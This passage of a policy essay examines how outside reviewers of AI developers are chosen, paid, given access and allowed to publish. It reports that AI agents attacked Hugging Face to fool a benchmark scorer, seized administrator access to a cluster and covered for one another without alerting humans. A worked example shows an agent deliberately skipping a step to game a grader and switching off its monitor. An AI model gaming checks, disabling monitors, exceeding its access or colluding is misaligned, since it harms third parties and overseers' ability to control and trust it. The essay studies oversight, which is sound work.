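However, this is a reason for delay, and it becomes much weaker once the company has had time to make repairs. It also applies to fewer findings than a company might like. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that malicious people could exploit to cause near-term harm and that have a specific technical fix. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws, which the policy treats separately. For instance, users are safer if they know that a model tends to deceive them.

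Developers hold information about other people as well. Anthropic doesn't let METR's team see customer data, and a company could fairly insist on removing names or private messages from a report. Totals and anonymous descriptions rarely expose anyone, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. Citing privacy is especially awkward when the third party is a victim. Hugging Face might have wanted to keep its remaining weaknesses private after the attack on it, but it might also have wanted everyone to know what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI's interests differed too much from Hugging Face's for OpenAI to decide on its behalf.

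Legal exposure is a real concern for developers. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company facing such a suit has good reason to keep its lawyers' advice from reviewers, and to settle in advance what the reviewers will do if a court demands their notes. It may also worry that readers will take an engineer's passing remark as an official admission. That worry is the best defence of the limits on what Apollo can publish from its conversations with employees. But a company shouldn't remove an accurate finding because it would help a plaintiff, since the liability comes from what the company did and the public has a strong interest in hearing about it.

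These are all reasons to withhold some of a reviewer's findings, but they are much weaker reasons to stop the reviewer from examining a subject at all. OpenAI kept its safeguards out of the Hugging Face investigation, yet that same summer it let METR and Redwood examine its monitoring system and kept most of the results private. Confidentiality therefore didn't require it to exclude safeguards altogether. Staff time is a better reason for a narrow scope. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reviews take engineers away from other work.

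### What reviewers hope to gain

Reviewers have to negotiate with developers because the law gives them little access. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither the Illinois audit law nor the EU's code gives outsiders access like an employee's, whereas the US laws they cite on nuclear plants, banks and meat producers provide for on-site inspection. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the incident, and that letting in outside researchers was also voluntary.

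That step produced new facts. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answer key. The investigators found that the agents could already work out the answers and were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would check for cheating. The investigators also found that some agents had ended their own runs early to help the others. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human to misbehaviour, but none did. Although OpenAI had limited the questions and the quotations, the report still changed what well-informed readers believed about the attack.

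The comparison with OpenAI's own account partly favours OpenAI. The company disclosed that agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, which was outside the investigators' scope. Platformer called OpenAI's discussion of this episode minimal. OpenAI's account drew partly on the investigators' work, so nobody outside the company can say how much it would have published without them.

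METR's October assessment of Anthropic also mattered, despite heavy redactions. NPR, apparently referring to this assessment, reported that it had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself.

Reviewers also hope that a first review will lead to a better one. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. The reasoning is that a limited review shows the company that outsiders can keep secrets and get their facts right, so the company has less to fear from the next review.

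OpenAI's work with CAISI is encouraging. It began with tests of what models could do in fields such as hacking and biology, and after more than a year it expanded to attacks on OpenAI's own products. But METR's history is better evidence, because companies have reasons to please a government that don't apply to a small nonprofit like METR. It went from a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 to employee-like access by October.

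Anthropic may have changed its mind for reasons other than trust, though. The Hugging Face attack, resignations and public warnings by Anthropic researchers, and the White House Accord all came in the months in between. ITPro says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act in November, although it quotes OpenAI as saying only that the new assessments support the company's commitments under the accord. If developers widened access because of pressure, they could narrow it again once the pressure fades.

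OpenAI's record is mixed. It intends to give Transluce about eight weeks in early 2027, up from six in the pilot, and has preliminarily agreed to a broader METR test of its monitoring if they can agree on the scope. But Altman promised employee-like access in September. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating "small improvements to access and scope" that month. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce says its access isn't employee-like, which supports the complaint.

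The hope of better access later can also affect the current review. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from the company during an evaluation. He writes a favourable report because he fears that anything less than a glowing one will lose him the job and any future invitations. The job offer makes this an extreme case, but an evaluator without one could also fear not being invited back. A developer that gives more access to reviewers it trusts may be rewarding them for keeping secrets or for mild findings, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

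Some reviewers also defend taking the developer's money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that, until the field has better sources of funding, the organisations they work for should generally pay the market rate. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a result, but a reviewer may still have an incentive to please the developer to win the next contract.

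### The contract talks of October 2026

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the later negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Reuters did not report a similar change at OpenAI.

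Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account mischaracterised some of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. But with new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

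Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, so their account deserves some caution. But the companies' replies are narrower than they appear. Anthropic did not deny seeking significant control in some of its discussions. OpenAI's description of its standard practice is hard to reconcile with METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve. A company can also control much of a report without approving the full text. Reuters saw a contract showing that labs can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the labs' consent.

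Anthropic's right to approve newcomers' reports is understandable, since people who have never worked with a company's internal data may misread it. But a right to comment would let Anthropic correct such mistakes, while a right to approve also lets it block an accurate report. If Anthropic rejected a newcomer's report and later gave the same reviewer wider rights, the public could not tell whether the reviewer had become more accurate or more agreeable.

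A reviewer can accept a developer's edits and still keep final approval of the text. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts" in October. OpenAI announced the four agreements a month later. It published protocols that cover dispute resolution, statements from employees and the period before publication, and the reviewers Transluce and Apollo summarised their own terms. Neither summary mentions a right for OpenAI to approve the full report. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or endangers intellectual property,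 but it agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

These terms are better for reviewers than what OpenAI reportedly wanted on 5 October, and better than the 2025 contracts that required OpenAI's written approval before any publication. Bargaining seems to have worked to that extent, though the reviewers had unusual help. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings.

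### Credit without scrutiny

The main objection to negotiated review is that it lets a developer take credit for independent scrutiny without submitting to it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case against the November agreements, arguing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or dictate different terms to each of them. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

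The timing supports the objection. When OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November, it said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord, but Transluce would not begin work until December. OpenAI could therefore claim some of the benefit before Transluce had tested anything, and it will probably keep some of it even if the reports are thin or heavily redacted. The accord doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews, so a narrow review may satisfy it as easily as a broad one.

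Defenders can reply that if a report states its terms, readers can discount it accordingly. Apollo considers it essential that OpenAI allows it to explain its conditions and limits publicly, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations.

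Disclosure works well for some restrictions. A reader who learns that the investigators' early transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity knows not to be too reassured by what those transcripts don't show. If OpenAI declines to attest to something that an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Disclosing a restriction works badly when the result itself has to stay secret, as with Transluce's results about OpenAI's internal-only models. If Transluce found that one of them was as dangerous as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, readers would see the same report as if it had found nothing. They would know about the restriction but not whether it had hidden anything serious. The board committee that receives the full findings would know, but that would help the public only if the committee acted.

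Readers also need to know the terms of a review before they can discount its findings, and the terms differ between the four assessors. Even Mother Jones, which examined the agreements critically, described METR's access as undefined, although OpenAI's announcement lists model checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records. Its criticism was more justified in Goodfire's case, where the promise of "deep access" gives readers very little information.

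The objection therefore counts more against how developers advertise these reviews than against the reviews themselves. The Hugging Face report was worth having despite its limits, but the public can learn almost nothing about whether a company is safe from a promise of future reports. A developer could answer much of the objection by claiming credit only after the reviewers publish, and by stating what it did not let them examine as prominently as the reviewers do.

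## The case for giving reviewers editorial control by contract

Transluce, Apollo and METR have different rights at OpenAI because each negotiated its own terms. Some researchers think developers can still choose whether to host a review, but that the most important terms should not be negotiable. Every reviewer a developer hosted would get a fixed minimum of rights, above all the final say over its own report.

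Part of the case is that shared contract terms would give reviewers more bargaining power. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided because no uniform rules exist. A small nonprofit that refuses OpenAI's terms loses the project, and OpenAI can offer it to someone else. If every serious reviewer asked for the same minimum terms, OpenAI would gain much less by switching. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors.

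Minimum terms would also spare readers from looking up the conditions of each review. Developers could accept such terms now, without a new law or source of funding.

### What the proposals require

The AI Evaluator Forum has produced two documents that reviewers can use in negotiations. One is AEF-1, a standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which Transluce plans to use at OpenAI. It gives evaluators a common way to describe their working conditions, which makes reviews easier to compare, but a standard that evaluators adopt among themselves can't bind a developer.

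Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum's 2026 statement endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility. Citing the Forum, they say evaluators should keep full editorial control, manage and disclose their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

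A public letter of 18 September, signed that day by more than 100 AI researchers, has very similar wording and is probably the same statement. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories also insisted that companies building the most advanced AI should not own or govern the evaluator. An evaluator whose staff hold shares in Anthropic would still meet this condition, so a contract would also need something like Anthropic's own rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

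Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, before embedded assessments of AI developers had begun. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want the field to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria, which is a stronger arrangement than having them confirm results on tests the company picked.

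The same paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Editorial control doesn't improve the evidence, because a reviewer who can publish anything may still have seen only what the company chose to show it.

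Charnock and colleagues therefore attach as much importance to access as to publication. They want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant further requests or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR similarly said that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

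| Term | Evaluators' 2026 statement | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No payment or reward that depends on findings | Urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent | No payment or reward that depends on findings |
| Equity | No frontier AI company may own or govern the evaluator | Auditors disclose financial relationships | Evaluators disclose and manage financial conflicts |
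| Other business | None of significance with frontier AI companies | Auditors stay free from commercial influence | No significant commercial ties with the developer under review |
| Access | Supports embedded assessments | Deep and secure, in proportion to the audit's scope and assurance level | Equal to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| Editorial control | Evaluator keeps it in full | Companies can correct facts but not unduly influence conclusions | Evaluator keeps it in full |
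| Redaction | No separate rule reported | The public may get a summary or a redacted version | Narrow grounds and a statement on whether the cuts are material |
| Escalation | No separate rule reported | Boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report | A senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government in serious cases |

The proposals differ most on payment. The evaluators' statement would let a developer pay its reviewer a flat fee, whereas Brundage and colleagues see the reviewer's financial dependence on the developer as a problem in itself. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument, because a flat fee removes the reward for a particular finding but not the reviewer's wish to be hired again. Still, a ban on payments that depend on findings is easier to write into a contract today than a new system of payment.

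Charnock and colleagues also propose protections that support editorial control without mentioning the text of a report. One is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without it, a reviewer who fears a lawsuit may soften its findings before anyone asks it to. The contract could also preserve reviewers' whistleblower rights and specify what they should do if a court demands their material.

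Familiarity can also soften a report. Someone who spends a year at a desk in Anthropic's offices will probably make friends there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews, or having colleagues who work outside the company check the findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of all the findings. The public would still learn that the review took place, when it happened and what it was for. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use it on the reports that the public most needs to read. They rightly call for guarantees that developers cannot block findings. Unlike the approval right in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, the clause would at least let outsiders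 know that a review had ended without a report, so they could ask why.

Existing agreements meet some of these conditions but not others. Anthropic's lowest tier fails on editorial control because it includes an approval right. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does well on redaction, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, which gives Apollo far less access than an employee has.

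### A model redaction procedure

A contract that allows "narrow" redactions still leaves the developer and the reviewer to argue over each cut, usually when the report is nearly finished and both are in a hurry. They could settle most of those arguments in advance with a procedure like the following, which builds on the proposals and on practices from earlier reviews:

1. The contract lists the only permitted grounds for a cut. Amodei has suggested four, which Charnock and colleagues repeat: the information is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer cannot add a fifth after reading the draft.
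2. For each cut, the developer names the ground and explains in writing what harm publication would cause. It isn't enough to write that the passage is confidential, since almost everything a reviewer sees inside the company is.
3. The developer has a fixed time, say ten working days, to send all its requests. After that the reviewer can publish whatever the developer has not challenged.
4. The reviewer writes substitute wording that removes the sensitive detail and keeps as much of the meaning as possible. It leaves a visible gap only if no wording would work.
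5. If they still disagree, either of them can appeal to a neutral person, who reads the original passage and decides within, say, five working days. Meanwhile the reviewer can publish the rest of the report.
6. The reviewer publishes a statement with the report. It gives the number of cuts on each ground, says whether any were material and records how the neutral person ruled.

"Commercially sensitive" is the ground most open to abuse, because a company could argue that any bad news will hurt its sales. The contract should define it as information that a competitor could use to build or run its own systems. That would cover a training method but not a finding that is merely likely to disappoint customers.

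The deadline gives the developer a reason to make all its requests at once. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI sent redactions on three dates over twelve days. Each round may have been justified, since the investigators were also revising their draft. But a reviewer who has already given way twice may be too tired to resist a third time. If the reviewer adds new material, the developer could get a few more days to check only that material.

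The appeal to a neutral person is the most unusual step. Transluce's disputes with OpenAI, for example, stay within the OpenAI organisations. The neutral person would have no position at the developer or the reviewer and no business with either. Both would choose this person before the review began, and the developer would complete its security checks then so that it could not delay an appeal indefinitely by prolonging them.

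Such people would be hard to find, because few experts in the field have no ties to the companies. But the neutral person would only have to decide whether the passage fell under one of the listed grounds and whether milder wording would protect the secret equally well, not whether the reviewer was right about the model. A retired judge with a technical adviser could probably do this. The developer and the reviewer could share the cost and appoint the person for several years, so that neither could punish an unwelcome decision. Charnock and colleagues mention having a third party hold evaluators' notes in escrow, which would also let the neutral person compare a disputed passage with the original evidence.

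The published statement is only useful if the contract defines "material" well. METR once gave an unqualified assurance about a report even though companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has better terms. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. A cut that leaves a conclusion true but impossible to check should count as material.

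A developer can influence a text without redacting it. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face draft also led the investigators to change its emphasis and tone, which a rule about redactions wouldn't cover. A contract could require all the developer's comments to be in writing and allow the reviewer to ignore any that don't correct a factual error. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, which would give the developer a fair way to object without changing the report.

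### The procedure applied to three passages

Suppose a reviewer has tested the system a developer uses to monitor its internal agents, and the developer asks for cuts to three passages in the draft review.

One passage quotes an agent's raw reasoning: "The stage-three grader only checks that my steps agree with each other, so I can leave out the hard one." The developer objects that this reveals how it grades answers in the third stage of training. A competitor could use that information, so the developer has valid grounds to object. The reviewer replaces the quotation with a labelled paraphrase, stating that the agent recognised that an automatic grader would not notice a missing step and left the step out on purpose.

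The paraphrase keeps the fact that matters for safety, that the agent knew it was cheating. If the developer prefers "the agent submitted an incomplete answer", the reviewer can refuse, because that wording hides the agent's intention without better protecting the training method. Readers cannot interpret the original words for themselves, and the statement on redactions should include this limitation.

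In another passage, the reviewer reports that the monitors checked 41,300 of the 2,065,000 sessions that the company's agents ran in September. The developer says the totals would show rivals how heavily it uses AI in its own research. This is also a fair objection, and the reviewer can meet it by writing that the monitors checked between 1 and 3% of sessions. The true figure is 2%, and readers can still see from the range that the company left nearly all sessions unchecked.

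The width of the range matters, though. If the company had promised to check at least 5% of sessions, a range of 1 to 3% would still show that it broke its promise, but a range of 1 to 10% would not. The developer should not be able to insist on a range that includes a threshold on which the conclusion depends.

According to the last passage, an agent switched off its monitor in 14 of 50 attempts and no alert reached a member of staff. The developer calls this commercially sensitive because customers might leave if they read it. That is not a valid ground for removing it, so the finding and the numbers stay in. A competitor can't build anything with the knowledge that another company's safeguard failed, and any customers who left would be reacting to a real failure.

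The developer may still ask the reviewer to withhold the exact command that the agents used, since an attacker could copy it. This is a security request, and the restriction should expire on a fixed date or when the developer has repaired the flaw, whichever comes first. The developer might also argue that the failure doesn't belong in the report's summary because no real damage followed. Charnock and colleagues warn of this kind of pressure to leave out near misses. With editorial control, the reviewer decides what goes in the summary.

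All this would achieve little if another clause in the contract barred the reviewer from publishing anything on certain subjects. For example, OpenAI doesn't have to justify cutting Transluce's results about its internal-only models, because Transluce has already agreed to leave them out. For the procedure to work, the contract would have to include a provision that no other clause limits what the reviewer can publish.

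### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September, the day of the evaluators' letter, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this includes alignment assessments, tests of safeguards, and red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations, but that figure doesn't show how much Faculty will earn from Anthropic.

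Accenture, which will now evaluate Anthropic's models, already buys Anthropic's tools and helps to sell them. The two companies have a joint business group that combines Accenture's knowledge of different industries with Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic announced that partnership, it also described a joint product to help companies put Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of their software development. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code.

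Anthropic has been fairly open about the payment problem. It said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, that the work is too urgent to wait for one, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tech Policy Press had earlier published a proposal for a pooled fund. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had made the same recommendation in a policy framework in June, and that it was talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots they would run with their own resources.

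Explaining its choice of Accenture, Anthropic said the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice and would bring that perspective to the evaluations. This is a sensible qualification for some of the work, because a consultant who has watched banks and hospitals use Claude may think of failures that an academic would miss.

But the evaluators' objection applies to this arrangement. The signatories of the September letter wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. The word "significant" could be hard to apply in borderline cases, but a joint business group and the largest Claude Code deployment are significant on any reasonable reading. Accenture therefore fails this condition, whether or not the signatories had the company in mind.

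Accenture does better on the other criteria. Anthropic doesn't own or govern it, and neither company has suggested that the fee depends on the findings. Editorial control is harder to judge. Anthropic said in September that many details were still being worked out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* later reported that Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Accenture also fails on editorial control.

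The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but it doesn't answer the objection about other business, because Anthropic could have paid a firm that doesn't sell Claude. The experience that Anthropic values in Accenture comes largely from the kind of business that creates the conflict, so Anthropic could not easily have had that experience without the conflict.

A stronger defence is that small nonprofits don't have enough people. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, and METR could hardly provide those at every leading developer with its present staff. A big consulting firm can recruit much faster. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, so Faculty need not be the only outsider. This would be a useful check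 if Faculty and METR examined the same questions, because readers could then compare their answers, but a weaker one if Anthropic gave each a different subject.

Accenture's interests favour thorough testing more than frank public reports, and the case for embedded evaluators depends heavily on the reports. Accenture's own programmers use Claude Code, so it has good reason to want to know about flaws, and Anthropic would not want to lose such a large account. But Accenture can get a flaw repaired by telling Anthropic privately, and publishing it could worry the clients both companies are selling Claude to.

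A good contract could reduce the conflict. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators under separate management from the joint business group and make sure nobody's bonus depends on both. Anthropic could give up any right of approval and publish the terms. Even then, Accenture's top executives would still be responsible for both businesses. Faculty's work may well make Anthropic's models safer, but Anthropic should describe it as paid consulting and reserve the word "independent" for evaluators who meet the letter's conditions.

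A reviewer that meets those conditions can still face doubts about its independence. METR refuses the companies' money, but AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt its independence, citing its connections with people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. Rules on payment and ownership don't cover friendships or shared professional circles. For those, the proposals rely mainly on disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods.

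### What a contract cannot control

The developer chooses its reviewer before either signs anything. Reuters reports that experts see this as a concern for evaluators' independence, and that some fear the companies could dictate how their systems are examined if no standards or legislation emerge. A developer that wants a mild report can get one without censorship by picking a reviewer with a gentle reputation, or one whose methods are unlikely to find the problem it is worried about. Even with full editorial control, that reviewer could publish a harmless report, and the redaction statement would truthfully report no cuts.

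The developer can also choose when a review takes place. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company with this choice may invite outsiders when it expects good results. They prefer continuous assessments, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident. This would give the company fewer chances to time a review to its advantage, but the company would first have to agree to this arrangement.

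Minimum terms also do not oblige a developer to renew. A reviewer might exercise every right in its contract, publish an accurate and damaging report, and never be hired by the company again. Contracts could make dropping a reviewer more awkward by running for two or three years, requiring several months' notice and allowing the reviewer to publish a final statement on why the work had ended. But the company could still wait for the contract to expire, and other reviewers would notice what had happened.

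Enforcement is another weak point. If a developer removed a passage without a valid ground, the reviewer's last resort would be to sue a much richer company whose cooperation it needs for its other work. Few nonprofits would do that over one passage. Publishing the contract's terms at the start would help, because journalists and rival reviewers could then recognise a breach, which would damage the developer's reputation.

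In addition to contracts, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need final government approval, and it could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. A firm that wrote flattering reports could then lose its right to audit anyone, which gives it a reason to be honest that no contract with the developer can supply. A developer could still choose the most agreeable accredited firm.

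## The case for reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays

Some researchers and legislators think neither accreditation nor better contracts will be enough. In their view, the conflict of interest remains as long as the developer can choose, fund or turn away the reviewer, even if the reviewer has the final say over its report.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI reviews with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. A bank that couldn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages received top grades that investors believed. The US government had officially designated these agencies, but this did not prevent the failure.

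The comparison with credit ratings is inexact, because a bank needed a good rating to sell its securities, whereas OpenAI can sell a model without a good report. But legislators have begun to attach benefits to good reports. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass verification under a Connecticut pilot programme can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. As favourable reviews become more valuable, developers will look harder for reviewers who will write them.

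### Four powers over a reviewer

A developer can choose the reviewer, pay them, limit what they see, or refuse a review altogether. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the others in place. METR's policy of declining fees, for example, deals only with payment.

A right to reject particular reviewers can also partly substitute for a right to choose one. Suppose five organisations are qualified to review a developer, and one is known to be lenient. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can pick the lenient one every time. If an outside body draws a name by lot, the chance of getting the lenient one falls to one in five. But if the developer can reject the first name without giving a reason, and the body then draws from the other four, the chance rises to two in five. With two rejections, it is three in five.

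Controlling a reviewer's access to evidence can have a similar effect to choosing or paying the reviewer. Even a very strict reviewer, picked by lot and paid with public money, would have struggled to get far with the 80 or so transcripts that OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators.

### A common fund and an assigned reviewer

Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed design for ending developers' power to choose and pay their reviewers. A law would require developers to pay a levy in advance into a common fund. Each company's fee would depend on how much reviewing its models need, with a sliding scale to keep the burden proportionate. A fund administrator would collect the money, select the reviewers and pay them. Neither developers nor reviewers would help govern it, and a separate body would decide which organisations qualify as reviewers.

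If one of OpenAI's models were due for review, qualified organisations would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee with fixed-term members would check each bid for technical quality, expertise and security, and would compare prices only among the bids that passed. If several were good enough, it would choose by rotation or open competition. OpenAI could object that a reviewer had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not ask for another reviewer just because it preferred them.

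The administrator would pay the reviewer for completing agreed stages of the work. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would tempt reviewers to exaggerate them.

A lottery among qualified reviewers would be simpler and would stop the administrator from picking favourites. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried something similar with pollution auditors. But AI reviewers are specialists, and a draw among all of them could assign SecureBio's biologists to examine a monitoring system. The draw would have to be limited to organisations that can do the particular job, and for some jobs there may be only one.

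Part of the fund would be a reserve for incidents, repeat tests and second opinions, and neither the companies nor the original reviewer could veto its use. In the Hugging Face investigation, a reserve could have paid for the computing that OpenAI supplied, and perhaps for a second team to check the first team's work.

The precedents for such a fund are less encouraging than its design. Kalkar and colleagues list several and note that two depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years, but the Board needs Meta to keep adding money. The International Accord, a safety scheme for garment workers, charges clothing brands on a sliding scale, but only brands that sign up have to pay.

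A compulsory levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their clinical trials, but they run the trials themselves. The closest match may be the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. But a study of air pollution doesn't usually decide whether a particular sponsor can sell a particular product, so the sponsors have less reason to interfere than an AI developer would.

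The proposal combines parts that have worked separately, but nobody has tested the combination on AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. They also have an interest in the proposal, since they work for organisations in the evaluation field, such as Humane Intelligence, and a compulsory fund would bring that field a lot of money.

### Access and publication

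A fund that assigns reviewers can't force developers to give them access. Under the same proposal, the reviewer's plan would list the information the reviewer needs, and the supervising body would check that the list was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative. If they still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Part of this process comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms that object to a researcher's data request to offer another way to meet it.

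The reviewer could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass the review by withholding documents. Transluce, by contrast, can only tell the public what OpenAI refused.

The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, could have asked the arbiter to let them query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI would probably have answered that the model was too dangerous to switch back on. The arbiter might well have agreed, but the company under investigation would not have made the decision.

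The proposal is weaker on publication. Only the developer and the supervising body would automatically get the full findings, and a regulator or court would get them if the developer had to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the review covered, its overall result and its limits, plus anonymous statistics from many reviews. The public learned far more from the Hugging Face report, even with OpenAI's redactions. Independence from the developer doesn't guarantee an informative public report, so an assigned reviewer would still need the publication rights that other researchers want to put in contracts.

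### Licensing, inspection and rotation

Licensing applies to the reviewer instead of the developer. A public or nonprofit body grants an organisation the right to do a certain kind of review, checks its work and can withdraw the licence. US bills often call a licensed reviewer an *independent verification organisation*. Kalkar and colleagues want each licence to cover only defined kinds of work, so that an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms couldn't assess hacking risks under the same licence.

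Inspectors would examine a sample of finished reviews, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. A reviewer whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. A reviewer with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its licence. A reviewer tempted to please a developer would know that an inspector might reopen the file a year later.

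An inspector who reads a reviewer's file can see when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. It is much harder to notice a question that the reviewer tactfully avoided, because the file contains nothing about it. Inspectors would therefore need to look at what the reviewer left out of its plan as well as at what it did.

Kalkar and colleagues would also bar reviewers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they review, as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Goodfire would be unlikely to get a licence to review OpenAI under that rule, because its work there is mainly meant to help the company's own researchers.

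Mandatory rotation replaces the reviewer after a fixed period. In US financial auditing, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down from it after five years. A reviewer that has to leave gains less by pleasing the developer and knows that a successor may find what it missed.

In AI reviews, rotating the individual reviewers would weaken friendships but not the institutional tie. If METR sent a different employee to Anthropic, that person would still work for an organisation that wants access to Anthropic's next model. Rotating the organisations would do more, although so few are capable of the work that the same one might be back within a few years. If the developer picks the replacement, rotation also gives it a regular opportunity to drop a strict reviewer without explaining why. Rotation is therefore much more useful when an outside body assigns the reviewers.

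### An investigator who needs no invitation

Routine reviews are a poor way to investigate accidents because the evidence may disappear before the next review. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations in that year.

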